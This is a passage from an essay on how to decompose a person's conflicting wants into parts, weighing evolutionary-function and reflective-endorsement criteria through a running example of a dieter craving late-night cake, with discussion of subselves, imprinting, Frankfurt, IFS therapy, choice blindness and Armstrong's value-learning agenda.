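If the woman kept choosing the cake with calorie-free sweetener, the evolutionary-function criterion would instead describe her craver as a part whose function is to get energy and which mistakes the sweetener for a source of energy every night.

This criterion treats a person's parts as the systems that evolved by natural selection for distinct tasks, such as finding food, escaping danger and keeping allies. Unlike diaries and brain scans, it provides a reason to reject Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed account, on which the woman wants to be ill. A system that aimed at illness is unlikely to have helped her ancestors have children.

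### What a part is for

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and also thumps. People have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the function and thumping is a side effect. Karen Neander later gave a specifically biological version, in which a trait's *selected function* is whatever earlier traits of the same type did that led natural selection to favour the genes behind them.

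A heart has the function of pumping blood because of its ancestry, so it keeps that function even when it stops pumping, which is why we can say that it has gone wrong. A thing can also have a function that it rarely performs. Ruth Millikan's example is sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs even though almost none of them do. Millikan also used biological roles and evolutionary history to explain what mental states are about, a theory that Camacho and Symons (2021) introduce in *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation*.

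Selected functions could therefore identify a part that does its job badly. Suppose a brain injury left the woman eating at random, regardless of her hunger or the food's effects. Her eating would have no goal by the stability criterion, because it would not adjust to its results. She would still have a system for getting energy by the evolutionary criterion, though a broken one.

The function of a part can be quite different from anything the person has in mind. *Fundamental motives* (Griskevicius and Kenrick, 2013) gives the example of a colleague who buys a chocolate brownie. She might explain that she was hungry or couldn't resist the smell, which is a *proximate* explanation. The *ultimate* explanation is that a taste for sugar and fat helped her ancestors survive when calories were scarce. These two explanations are closely related, but often proximate and ultimate explanations are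 not. The proximate cause of bird migration is that the days get shorter, while the ultimate cause is that the best places to feed and mate change with the seasons.

### Seven subselves or fifteen motives

The psychologist Douglas Kenrick and the marketing researcher Vladas Griskevicius have proposed a complete set of parts. They list seven challenges that our ancestors had to meet to leave descendants: avoiding physical harm, avoiding disease, making friends, gaining status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and caring for family. They argue that a separate motivational system evolved for each, because a good solution to one problem can be a bad solution to another. For example, a person who talks to a stranger at a party may make a friend but may also catch an infection.

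Each system responds to its own cues. Darkness or an angry face activates self-protection, and a cough activates disease avoidance. The active system then changes what the person notices, remembers and prefers, and even how they decide. In *Subselves and the Modular Mind* (2011), Kenrick calls the systems subselves and adds an aggregation rule, taken from the cognitive scientist Colin Martindale, that turns the list into a full decomposition. Under this rule, only one subself can be in charge at a time, and it suppresses the others, much as neurons in the eye suppress their neighbours, which sharpens edges.

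The list has no subself that craves late-night cake, because all seven challenges are social. Griskevicius and Kenrick set food and shelter aside as needs that humans share with every other animal. The dieter might count as the subself that looks for a mate, since they cite research in which women thinking about mating became more willing to take diet pills, even when they knew the pills could be dangerous. The list has also changed. Kenrick's 2011 essay names six subselves, leaving out disease avoidance. A later book by Kenrick and Lundberg-Kenrick, *Solving Modern Problems with a Stone-Age Brain*, still has seven motives in its subtitle but gives basic survival a chapter.

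Aunger and Curtis (2013), in *The Anatomy of Motivation*, arrive at fifteen motives from the same evolutionary premise. They begin with two tasks, survival and reproduction, and three ways to get better at them: improving one's body, one's situation or one's skills. They derive eight needs from these, then ask which features of human life divide a need into separate problems. The need to avoid damage, for example, becomes two motives, because predators attack from outside and parasites from within.

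| Griskevicius and Kenrick | Nearest motives in Aunger and Curtis |
|---|---|
| Self-protection | Fear |
| Disease avoidance | Disgust |
| Making friends | Affiliate, justice |
| Status | Status |
| Finding a mate | Lust, attract |
| Keeping a mate | Love |
| Caring for family | Nurture |
| No counterpart | Hunger, comfort, hoard, create, curiosity, play |

The craver corresponds to hunger, one of the fifteen motives on this list, but the dieter corresponds to none of them. Aunger and Curtis reserve the word "motive" for systems whose goals a person can reach in a short bout of activity, such as a meal. They class losing weight as a long-term plan that depends on conscious control, not as a motive. So two careful attempts to derive our parts from evolution disagree about which side of the woman's conflict is a part.

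Better evidence about prehistory might not settle the disagreement, because much of the disagreement is about how finely to divide a task. Our ancestors had to make themselves attractive and have sex, whether we count these as two tasks, as the one task of finding a mate, or as parts of the single task of reproducing.

*Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* (2021), by Aunger, Foster and Curtis, tested whether survey answers cluster into the fifteen motives that Aunger and Curtis had proposed. In the survey, 510 people in Britain rated 150 statements, ten for each motive. The fifteen motives scored 0.32 on one standard index of fit, where the target was at least 0.9. Dropping comfort raised the score to 0.74, and keeping only the three best statements for each remaining motive raised it to 0.87. The paper concluded that fourteen motives are distinct, which is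 generous to the theory. *Network psychometric-based identification and structural analysis*, by Aunger, Gallyamova and Grigoryev, reanalysed the same answers and recovered all fifteen motives, but only after an algorithm had picked the three statements per motive that went together best. The three it picked for comfort are about being ticklish, lying in and spending all day in a dressing gown.

A survey like this also compares people with one another. If people who enjoy eating more than most also enjoy shopping for food more than most, then appetite varies from person to person, but it doesn't follow that any of them contains a separate part that wants to eat.

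### Can a film clip change who is in charge?

A more direct test is to activate a motive and observe how a person's preferences change. If the subselves take turns, a cue for one of them should change choices that have little to do with the cue. Collins's review of Kenrick and Griskevicius's *The Rational Animal* describes an experiment in which people watched a clip from either the horror film *The Shining* or the romance *Before Sunrise*, and then saw advertisements. Those who had watched the horror film preferred products advertised as popular, while those who had watched the romance preferred products advertised as unique. The proposed explanation is that frightened people seek safety in numbers, while people looking for a mate want to stand out.

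In *Economic Decision Biases and Fundamental Motivations* (2012), Li, Kenrick and colleagues studied loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing a sum of money more than one would enjoy gaining it. In three experiments, getting men to think about mating eliminated their loss aversion. Griskevicius and Kenrick report that thoughts of danger strengthened it. Results like these would be good evidence for subselves, because a single set of stable preferences would not predict them.

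David Shanks and colleagues could not reproduce the romantic effects. In 2015 they published eight attempts, with more than 1,600 participants in all, to show that thoughts of mating alter men's spending, risk-taking or loss aversion, and all eight failed. They also plotted the published results by effect size and precision. Small studies are imprecise, so by chance some should overestimate an effect and others underestimate or miss it. Replication Index's *Replicability Report No.2* (2016) notes that the plot instead showed clear bias, as it would if studies that found nothing had stayed unpublished. Discover's *Reproducibility crisis the plot thickens* concludes that romantic priming probably doesn't exist.

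Some of the original researchers objected that the replications had used weak prompts, and Shanks's group replied that the objectors had confused different outcome measures. The wider theory still has defenders, and *Fundamental Motives Illuminate a Broad Range of Individual and Cultural Variations*, a review written a decade after the theory appeared, presents the same seven systems. Men may well take more risks around attractive women, as Collins thinks, even if pictures and stories in a laboratory are a poor way to show it. But the failed replications damage the aggregation rule more than the list of systems. A person could have seven evolved concerns and weigh them all together, and the case for seven selves that take turns rested largely on experiments in which a small cue seemed to switch control from one self to another.

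### Functions without wants

An evolved system, like a module, is not necessarily a subagent. The woman's kidneys, for example, have an evolved function but no preferences.

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, trace forty years of argument about mental modules to a confusion between levels of description. A mind can be described as a person who believes things, wants things and makes decisions, or as a set of mechanisms that each take in certain information and do something with it. Pietraszewski and Wertz argue that the two sides mistook claims at one level for claims at another, so the question of whether the mind consists entirely of modules was never well posed.

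The word "subself" can lead to the same mistake. At the level of the person, the woman moves away from a coughing man because she doesn't want to catch a cold. At the level of mechanisms, some system detects signs of infection and makes her keep her distance. The two descriptions are compatible, and neither includes a separate agent inside her with its own fear of colds.

### Genes from the mother and genes from the father

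So far the criterion has assumed that all of a person's parts evolved to serve the same end. The biologist David Haig studies cases in which they did not, and in Edge's *Genomic Imprinting* he works through one involving J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of evolutionary genetics. Suppose Haldane can give up his life to save three half-brothers who share his mother but not his father. Each half-brother has a one-in-two chance of carrying a given gene that Haldane got from his mother. The sacrifice destroys one copy of that gene and saves one and a half on average, so natural selection would favour a maternal gene that made him do it. The half-brothers inherited nothing from Haldane's father, so the sacrifice would destroy one copy of a paternal gene and save none.

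Most genes have the same effect whichever parent they came from. Suppose a person could save three drowning half-brothers by sacrificing their own life. Each half-brother has, on average, a one in four chance of carrying a copy of such a gene, so the sacrifice would save three-quarters of a copy for one lost, and selection would favour letting them drown. But some genes are *imprinted*, meaning their activity depends on which parent they came from. Selection on imprinted genes can push the same person's behaviour in two directions, and Haig speaks of "different agents within the self".

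Haig's best-known example is Prader-Willi syndrome, which affects about one baby in 25,000, according to National Geographic's *Mothers, Children, and Genes in Conflict*. Haig and Wharton (2003), in *Prader-Willi syndrome and the evolution of human childhood*, attribute it to the loss of activity in a group of genes on chromosome 15 that normally work only when they come from the father. Producing milk uses the mother's resources and may leave her with less for later children, who might have a different father. The present father's genes would therefore gain more than the mother's if the baby demanded a lot of milk. Babies with the syndrome, who lack the influence of these paternal genes, show almost no interest in feeding, which fits the theory.

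By the age of three, however, the same children are insatiably hungry and obsessed with finding food. Haig argues that this also reflects genetic conflict, noting that the change comes at about the age of weaning. A child who eats plenty of other food needs less from its mother, so the father's genes may normally limit its appetite for other food. The explanation is ingenious, but a theory that can account for both too little appetite and too much is harder to test than one that predicts only one of the two.

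If we take selected function strictly, Haig's argument suggests that a person's deepest division is into two subagents, one for each parent's genes. Few people would accept this as a guide to what anyone wants. A girl with Prader-Willi syndrome is hungry, and a doctor who cares about her wants has to deal with that hunger and whatever else she cares about. It would be bizarre for the doctor to also count a preference for less food on behalf of paternal genes that do not work in her body.

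The division would also miss most inner conflict. *Genomic Imprinting and the Evolutionary Psychology of Human Kinship* (2011) explains that imprinting should mainly affect how people treat *asymmetric* kin, those related to them more closely through one parent than the other. The theory predicts no such effect on how people treat strangers, and it gives no obvious reason for a grown woman's maternal and paternal genes to conflict over a slice of cake that she eats alone.

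A person whose genes conflict need not feel torn. *Does intragenomic conflict predict intrapersonal conflict?* (2016) examines the suggestion by Haig and other biologists that imprinting explains some of our struggles with ourselves. Imprinted genes can affect how large the body and brain grow. If one set promotes growth and the other limits it, the result may simply be a medium-sized child. Similarly, opposed genetic effects on appetite could produce one moderate appetite, with no part of the person opposing it.

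### Wants that evolution did not select

Some of what people care about most has no selected function of its own. A love of mathematics, for example, did not evolve because it helped people's ancestors have more children. On Aunger and Curtis's list, it would fall under curiosity, which evolved to reduce uncertainty about things like food and danger, or under play, which evolved to build skills. That may explain where the love came from, but it doesn't describe well what a mathematician wants. A detailed map of the local fruit trees would serve the function of curiosity much better than a theorem, but it would not please her at all.

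The aim of an ordinary desire can also differ from its evolutionary function. Lust evolved because it led to children, but a couple who use contraception have not frustrated their own desire.

A defender could widen the notion of function, as some philosophers do, so that learning can confer functions as well as evolution. The mathematician's interest might then have the function of producing proofs, because the pleasure of earlier proofs sustained it. This helps with mathematics, but the criterion then excludes much less. Eating cake at eleven has also brought the woman pleasure in the past, so on the wider view it too has a function, without any appeal to her ancestors.

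Donald Davidson imagined a creature with no history of either kind. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally assembles an exact physical copy of him out of other matter. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014) quotes Davidson's denial that the copy could recognise anyone, since it has never met them. It also quotes Millikan's stronger claim that a similar accidental double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, because its evolutionary history would be wrong.

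Suppose a copy of the woman appeared in her kitchen at eleven o'clock. The copy would choose fruit, cake or nothing with the same probabilities as the woman, and any drug or change of menu would affect them both in the same way. The criterion implies that the copy has no subagents, because natural selection built none of her systems. Yet if she asked for food, it would be strange to refuse her on the grounds that none of her systems had the function of getting her to eat.

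Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, argues that such cases are no objection because the theory is a scientific account of what mental states actually are. Chemists who identify water with H₂O need not worry about an imaginary liquid that merely looks like water. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, thinks this reply fails and constructs a similar objection using only real organisms. Papineau's reply is more convincing when the aim is to explain how behaviour arises than when it is to decide whose wants count. Every person we will ever meet has ancestors, so an explanation of behaviour that covers only people with ancestors loses nothing in practice. But to decide whose wants count, we need to know why a want counts, and the copy in the kitchen suggests that ancestry is not the reason.

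The post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests another way to avoid this problem. It distinguishes things that some process has optimised from things that only look optimised, meaning that we can predict many of their features by assuming they serve a purpose well. Swampman's heart looks optimised in this sense, and so would the copy's appetite. But this replaces history with predictive success, and rival sets of purposes may predict equally well, which is the same problem the shortest-description criterion has.

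### Parts and weights

The most defensible version of the criterion is that we might use evolutionary function to identify a person's parts, but not to decide how much each should count. Aunger and Curtis come close to this position. They leave honesty, equality and peace off their list because these are not evolved responses to recurring problems, but they call such values laudable. The mathematician's love of proofs could likewise matter a great deal even if it belongs to no evolved part.

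This reply rules out the worst verdicts, including the one about paternal genes, but the number of parts can still affect the result if we later weigh the parts against each other. If every part had an equal vote, mating and family would have three of the seven votes (43%) on Griskevicius and Kenrick's list, and four of the fifteen (27%) on Aunger and Curtis's. To avoid this, we have to base the weights on something other than the list.

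The evolutionary account is still useful to a husband deciding whether to lock the larder to keep his wife from the cake. Her appetite evolved among people who could not count on their next meal, so he has reason to expect that the sight and smell of cake will tempt her even after a large dinner. Whether he should lock it depends on how much her enjoyment of the cake matters compared with her wish to be thinner, and she can judge that better than he could from how her appetite evolved.

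## The person's own reflective endorsement

The simplest way to find out which of the woman's wants should count is to ask her. She might say that she wants to be thinner, that the cake is a nuisance, and that she would be grateful if somebody locked the larder. Under the reflective-endorsement criterion, her answer has authority if she has thought it over, because the wants and the life are hers.

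The criterion handles well some cases that other criteria handled badly. The compulsive hand-washer can disown his urge to wash and endorse his wish to be patient, and the mathematician doesn't have to show that a love of proofs helped her ancestors.

A person can endorse a want, as when she says that the wish to be thinner is really hers, or a description of herself, as when she says that she consists of a dieter and a craver. Philosophers have mostly written about endorsing wants. When she endorses a want, she takes a stand on how to live, and it is hard to see who could overrule her. But a description of herself is at least partly a claim about how her behaviour arises, and people can be wrong about that.

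### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known theory in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have first-order desires, such as a desire for cake, and also desires about those desires. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move you to act. Merely wanting to have a desire is not enough. Frankfurt imagines a man who would like to know how it feels to crave heroin but does not want the craving to make him take any.

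Frankfurt compares three addicts who all take the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When the craving wins, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own. The willing addict is glad of his craving. *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that if it faded, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back. The *wanton* addict may also have conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which wins.

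If the woman resembles the unwilling addict, locking the larder helps her act on the desire she wants to act on. If she resembles the willing addict, locking it is an imposition. If she is a wanton about cake, the criterion does not determine an answer, although she still has desires and her husband still has to decide whether to lock the larder.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, instead separates *desiring* something from *valuing* it, or judging it good or worth pursuing. A squash player who is losing badly might want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. More often, people value what they desire, but less than the strength of the desire would suggest. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims that they would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make for a good and defensible life.

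Watson takes care to leave room for valuing appetite. Hunger makes people want to eat regardless of their views on eating, yet most people also value being hungry and then having dinner. They would feel a loss if tasteless capsules nourished them and their appetite never came back. So the woman might disown her craving for cake at eleven o'clock and still not want a doctor to abolish her taste for it.

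Michael Bratman ties endorsement to practical reasoning. On his account, a person identifies with a desire by deciding to treat it as a reason when planning and acting, and then doing so. If the woman leaves cake off the shopping list and gives no weight to the pleasure she will miss, she is treating her wish to be thinner as a reason and her craving as an obstacle. Her husband can observe some of this, so he doesn't have to rely entirely on what she says.

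In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard goes further and argues that people make themselves into one agent by acting on principles they can accept as a whole person, rather than having a unified self before they act. She compares a person to a city with a constitution, and rejects the picture of the mind as a battle that the stronger side wins. A city acts when its decision goes through the proper procedure, and a riot is not one of its acts even if the rioters get their way. McDonald objects that this approach does not adequately allow for responsibility for wrong or irrational acts. If eating the cake was like a riot, and so not the woman's own act, it is hard to explain why she should apologise for finishing the slice she had promised to save for her sister.

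### What gives the endorsing part its authority?

Watson also raised the main difficulty for Frankfurt. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so it only adds another desire to the conflict. The woman may want to act on her wish to be thinner, but she may also want to stop fussing and let herself enjoy the cake. If we appeal to a third-order desire to settle this, we can ask why that desire should be decisive, and so on without end.

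Frankfurt anticipated the problem. He replied that when someone identifies *decisively* with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders at once and leaves no further question. Watson thought this arbitrary, since it seems to amount to refusing to consider any higher orders.

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt defended the reply by comparing reflection to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking forever. It would be arbitrary to stop because she is tired, but not because she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Similarly, an endorsement is *wholehearted* when the person has no reservations left and sees no reason to expect any. The comparison is less helpful than it looks. Repeated checks of a sum agree because it has a right answer, but repeated reflections on what to want might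 agree only because the same part of the person does the reflecting each time.

Frankfurt later relied on *satisfaction*, meaning that the person has no tendency to want to change their inner state. Satisfaction is not a further desire, so it needs no higher desire to endorse it. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that Frankfurt's answers stop the regress, but argues that identification is too strong a criterion of personhood and satisfaction too weak. Many people never commit to anything without reservations, while someone who has given up may be perfectly satisfied, and a person with anorexia may be wholehearted about not eating. Christian Rostbøll holds that it also matters how a person came to be satisfied. If years of remarks about her weight wore the woman down until she no longer minded dieting, her satisfaction is a poor reason to keep her on the diet.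 *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* objects to the ideal itself, arguing that treating inner harmony as healthy and a consistent will as ethically ideal has substantial drawbacks.

In his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) treats love, alongside reason, as a source of "decisive motivations" and of strict limits on what people do. This seems true to life, since a father who gets up for a crying baby doesn't wait for a higher-order desire to approve of his concern. Frankfurt's account explains why people stop reflecting, but we would still need a reason to give special weight to the desire at which they stop.

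Watson avoids this problem by starting with actions instead of desires. The woman first asks what is worth doing tonight, and only afterwards, if at all, which of her desires she wants to win. She can question any of her values, but only by relying on others she still holds, so she can never question all of them at once. This is a better answer than Frankfurt's because it doesn't need a highest desire.

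However, this criterion requires the woman to have a standpoint. Watson allows that some conflicts within a person may be irresolvable, and suspects that someone with a severe enough split has no standpoint at all. He also notes that a desire can influence a person's judgement for as long as it lasts. At eleven o'clock the woman may sincerely judge that cake is worth having, and Watson expects that in a cool moment she will regret the desire's influence. She probably will, but the dieter tends to be in charge in cool moments, so trusting them favours the dieter. Bernheim and Rangel made the same point about choices made at a distance.

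In terms of subagents, the objection is that one of the parts has to do the endorsing. If the dieter is the part that answers whenever the woman reflects, her endorsement of the dieter is the dieter endorsing itself. This need not worry her husband much, because he wants an answer she will stand by, and he has one if she has held to the same wish through several years of temptation. It is more of a problem for anyone who hopes endorsement will reveal which part has authority, because they must first assume that the part that answers is the right one to ask.

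### From endorsed wants to endorsed parts

None of these philosophers set out to list a person's parts. Watson comes closest, since he agrees with Plato that people have independent sources of motivation. But he points out that we cannot tell where a want comes from just by knowing what it is for. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, because eating is pleasant, or for all three reasons at once.

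An endorsed want can still narrow the possible decompositions. Suppose the woman says that, if she had her way, she would eat fruit on eight evenings in ten, cake on one and nothing on one. These are exactly the dieter's preferences, so we can take the dieter as the part she endorses. If she has only one other part and we know the dieter's weight in the pool, logarithmic pooling determines what the other part wants.

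| Weight of the dieter | Other part: fruit | Other part: cake | Other part: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| One fifth | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

If the dieter has half the weight, it opposes the craver, which wants cake most, but if it has a fifth, it opposes a part that slightly prefers fruit. Her endorsement has removed most of the freedom that Lee and colleagues found, but it doesn't settle whether any part of her wants cake most. To settle that, she would also have to know how much the dieter influences what she does. That is a causal question, on which she has no more authority than on the amount of dopamine in her striatum.

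A person might accept a description of her parts without meaning it as a claim about what causes her behavior. When she calls her craving a visitor, she may just be saying how she intends to treat it, and she can hardly be mistaken about that intention.

### Asking clients to find their parts

Internal Family Systems (IFS) is a form of psychotherapy that asks people directly to describe their parts. Richard Schwartz developed it in the 1980s, partly through work with people who had eating disorders. Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress*. The client pays attention to a passing thought, feeling or bodily sensation and notices her attitude towards it. If she feels hostile or frightened, the therapist takes this as a sign that another part has appeared, and they turn to that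 part instead. They repeat this until she feels compassion, which IFS attributes to the *Self*, a core of awareness distinct from all the parts. She waits until then to revisit the painful memories that some of her parts carry.

Therapists expect to find certain kinds of part. *When the clinician becomes the manager* (Strobel, 2026) describes three kinds. *Exiles* are young, wounded parts that carry shame or terror. *Managers* run daily life so as to keep the exiles out of awareness, and *firefighters* act urgently when an exile breaks through anyway, typically by bingeing. The woman's dieter would therefore be a manager and her craver a firefighter, and both would be protecting her from an exile that appears in neither of her two-part decompositions.

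Adding the exile could make a practical difference. Strobel, who writes about suicidal patients, proposes as a hypothesis to test that pressing on one side of such a conflict tends to strengthen the other, and that a clinician who sides with the manager may teach the patient to hide what the firefighter wants. If something similar happened with food, locking the larder might make the woman crave cake more and be less willing to admit it.

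IFS makes good use of evidence that other methods ignore. If somebody asked, the woman might notice within minutes that her craving arrives with shame, which a diary of her evenings would not record. But part of the answer is built into the method. According to IFS, a client who reflects carefully and concludes that she dislikes her craving has not reached the Self, because dislike is a sign of another part. IFS also teaches that every part means well, so a client who ends up endorsing an account of her well-meaning parts may have discovered this about herself, or she may have learned the theory. Strobel concedes that the Self is a debatable idea and that the parts may be only a useful heuristic.

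Clients' improvement in therapy doesn't show that the parts they found are real. In *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to a programme based on IFS or to one called Nature-Based Stress Reduction for Trauma Survivors. Both programmes had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. The IFS patients attended more of the group sessions and were more satisfied with them. Symptoms fell significantly in both groups, with no significant difference between the two. In *New Research Milestone*, IFS Institute calls the reductions large and discloses that its non-profit partner funded the trial, which an independent team ran.

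A trial of this size could easily miss a modest advantage for either programme. But patients also recovered considerably in the programme that was not built around parts, so recovery in the parts-based programme gives little reason to believe that the parts exist.

Ally and colleagues followed 30 patients through the same IFS programme, without a control group, to see what changed along with their symptoms. Of these, 24 completed the study. PTSD symptoms fell more in patients who gained more in self-compassion and in *decentering*, the ability to see a thought or feeling as a passing event instead of being caught up in it. Saying "a part of me is terrified" may well help with decentering, whether or not anything in the brain corresponds to the part. None of the questionnaires included a question about whether patients had identified the right parts. Much smaller studies could not settle that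 question either. For example, *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues, 2025) had ten participants and no comparison group.

A more informative trial would let some clients work with the parts they had identified for themselves and have therapists steer others towards a different set. If both groups improved equally, we would know that relief does not depend on finding particular parts. If the first group improved more, that would be more interesting, although people might work harder with a description they had chosen.

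### Explaining choices they did not make

Therapists who use IFS rely on people being able to look inward and report what they find. Experiments on *choice blindness* suggest that people sometimes invent what they report. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005). Participants looked at pairs of women's faces and said which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the picture they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to give them the rejected picture instead. Participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment.

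Many participants explained why they had chosen the face in their hand, sometimes by mentioning features that only the wrong face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that the reasons people gave for swapped and real choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotion. So if the woman speaks fluently and with feeling about why she eats at night, that is weak evidence that she is right.

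People might know themselves better on subjects that matter more to them than which of two strangers has the nicer face. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, therefore tried the trick with moral opinions. Participants filled in a survey on general principles and current controversies, and a hidden mechanism then reversed two of the opinions they had just stated. When they discussed their answers, they missed most of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one. They often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

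Both experiments counted a swap as detected only if the participant mentioned it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice and keep quiet. They tested 64 people on a computer, 41 with photographs and 23 with faces. In 8 of 30 trials, the screen showed the rejected picture for five seconds before participants were asked to explain their choice. The researchers measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and afterwards told them about the swaps and asked them to identify the trials with swaps.

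Participants' pupils widened when they saw a swapped picture, whether or not they reported the swap, and people later admitted noticing more swaps than they had mentioned. Grassi and colleagues conclude that participants weren't blind to their choices but hesitated to speak up. That seems right for the swaps people could later identify, but it is less certain for the rest, since a pupil might respond to something unexpected before the person is aware of it.

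If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the earlier experiments implied, which supports the criterion. But it also means that people will defend a choice they know they didn't make because an experimenter seems to expect it. A therapist who says "so it's the lonely part of you that wants the cake" can exert more of this pressure than an experimenter with photographs. Grassi and colleagues also cite reports that false feedback can change what people later prefer. If so, the woman might agree out of politeness at first, and the therapist's description might later become true of her.

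### The true self and the approved self

Other people may also judge her true self by what they themselves approve of. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), Newman, Bloom and Knobe found that observers were more likely to attribute behaviour to a person's "true self" when they considered it morally good than when they considered it bad. A second study showed that this depended on the observers' own values, as liberals and conservatives who disagreed about what was good also tended to disagree about which behaviour came from the true self.

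The third study described someone whose beliefs and feelings conflicted, and varied which of the two supported which side. Observers' values affected where they located the true self, whether the side they approved of was a belief or a feeling. This is evidence against the idea that people locate the true self only in feelings, or only in considered beliefs, and that the link with moral approval is accidental.

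The woman's husband should therefore be suspicious of his impression of who she really is. He will tend to see the dieter as the real woman if he admires self-discipline, and the one who enjoys her cake if he thinks diets are silly. The woman may judge herself in the same way. On Watson's view, she would be right to do so when deciding which wants to stand by, since her values are her standpoint. But she would be wrong to treat the result as evidence about how her mind works.

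Her own values may also owe a good deal to other people. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), a post about teaching machines what people want, Jan Kulveit describes the mind as many subsystems, each of which tracks something, such as hunger or social status, and prompts action when it is not as it should be. Much of what the conscious, narrating part does is deal with other people and justify the person to them. If we consult only this part, Kulveit argues, we may learn mostly the norms of the person's society. He calls this picture a best guess and says he has no formal training in neuroscience.

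Watson has a partial answer. He describes people who recoil from divorce because of how they were brought up, though they see no justification for staying married. Their aversion is not one of their values, because their judgement doesn't support it. The woman could examine her wish to be thin in the same way, and might find that it belongs to her mother. But this works only if her judgement is independent of her upbringing, and Kulveit worries that the part of her that judges is also the part most concerned with social rules.

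Kulveit adds that carefully chosen questions can draw answers from different subagents. "Would you like to fit into last summer's dress?" prompts the dieter to answer, and "Do you want to spend the rest of your life refusing cake?" the craver. The woman might honestly answer yes to one and no to the other. A husband who wants a particular answer can pick the question that will get it, and a machine that had learned how she responds could do so far more effectively.

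A commenter on the post was more hopeful, and thought it would help to see a mind as a collection of agents, because we would then only need a fair way to divide things between them. But to divide things fairly we have to know who the agents are, and we were supposed to learn that from the woman's answers. Kulveit also considers taking the whole person as the guide, including how the parts reach decisions together. He points out that the balance among the parts might change once the person could think for longer or more powerfully than people now do.

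### Better reflection, different endings

Defenders of the criterion often say that the answer that counts is the one the woman would give after ideal reflection, with all the facts and no pressure, rather than the one she gives today. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines this idea as *idealizing subjectivism*, the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after some ideal process. The view makes sense of simple errors. One of Carlsmith's characters wants his puppy to be happy, but he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew it was an unconscious robot that aliens made as a prank.

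Most inner conflicts do not rest on a mistake of this kind, and someone also has to decide what counts as ideal reflection. Carlsmith thinks the result may depend on the order in which a person learns things, even if they learn all of them eventually. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel will regard it as brainwashing, but if she reads it she will regard it as an insight. We can't ask which view is correct to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, because on this theory the outcome of ideal reflection determines which view is correct.

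Similarly, if the woman read a history of the diet industry and then talked to her doctor, she might conclude that her wish to be thin was never really hers. If she talked to her doctor first, she might read the same history as a list of excuses, even though she would end up with the same information.

One solution is to let the person choose how to reflect. Carlsmith asks why her wants about reflection should outrank her other wants, a question that also arises for Armstrong's use of preferences about preferences. If she found that her favourite method would lead her to give up something she loves, she could reasonably lose confidence in the method. Another solution is to use whichever method she would approve of after using it. But people can easily approve of a process that has changed their values, and Carlsmith points out that even someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips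 could easily approve of the brainwashing. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) also argues that idealisation produces too many ideal selves to give a definite answer, and proposes a single perspective from which to assess their advice.

The many possible endings may have a lot in common. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. Presumably hardly any of the woman's possible selves would say that she wants to be ill, the reversed account that the simplicity criterion could not exclude. They might well disagree about cake, though, and even more about her parts. She might recognise a manager and a firefighter in herself after a year of IFS, or a mate-seeking subself after a year of reading Kenrick and Griskevicius, and either would probably feel like a discovery.

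Carlsmith concludes that a person's hypothetical selves can't tell the person what to value unless the person chooses to let them, and that people must to some extent create themselves. This is close to Korsgaard's view. It suggests that when the woman decides to live by her wish to be thinner, she is helping to make the wish hers, not reporting something her husband could have worked out beforehand by simulating her reflections. If she later changes her mind, he can't use what she used to say to justify keeping the larder locked.

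## Armstrong's programme of normative assumptions and meta-preferences

Stuart Armstrong also thinks a person's opinion of their own wants should count, but he gives it limited weight instead of the final say. In 2019 he published a research agenda for combining one person's conflicting preferences into a single *utility function*, which gives every possible outcome a score. He intended it for AI systems that would have to learn what people want, although most of the construction concerns people. He starts from preferences found inside the head, much as the separate-mechanism criterion does, and then adjusts their weights according to the person's views about them.

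### An assumption that no observation supplies

Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone does not reveal what someone wants, even to an observer who favours simple explanations. The observer has to add a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a preference or a mistake. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare this to machine learning from partly labelled data, with normative assumptions serving as the labels.

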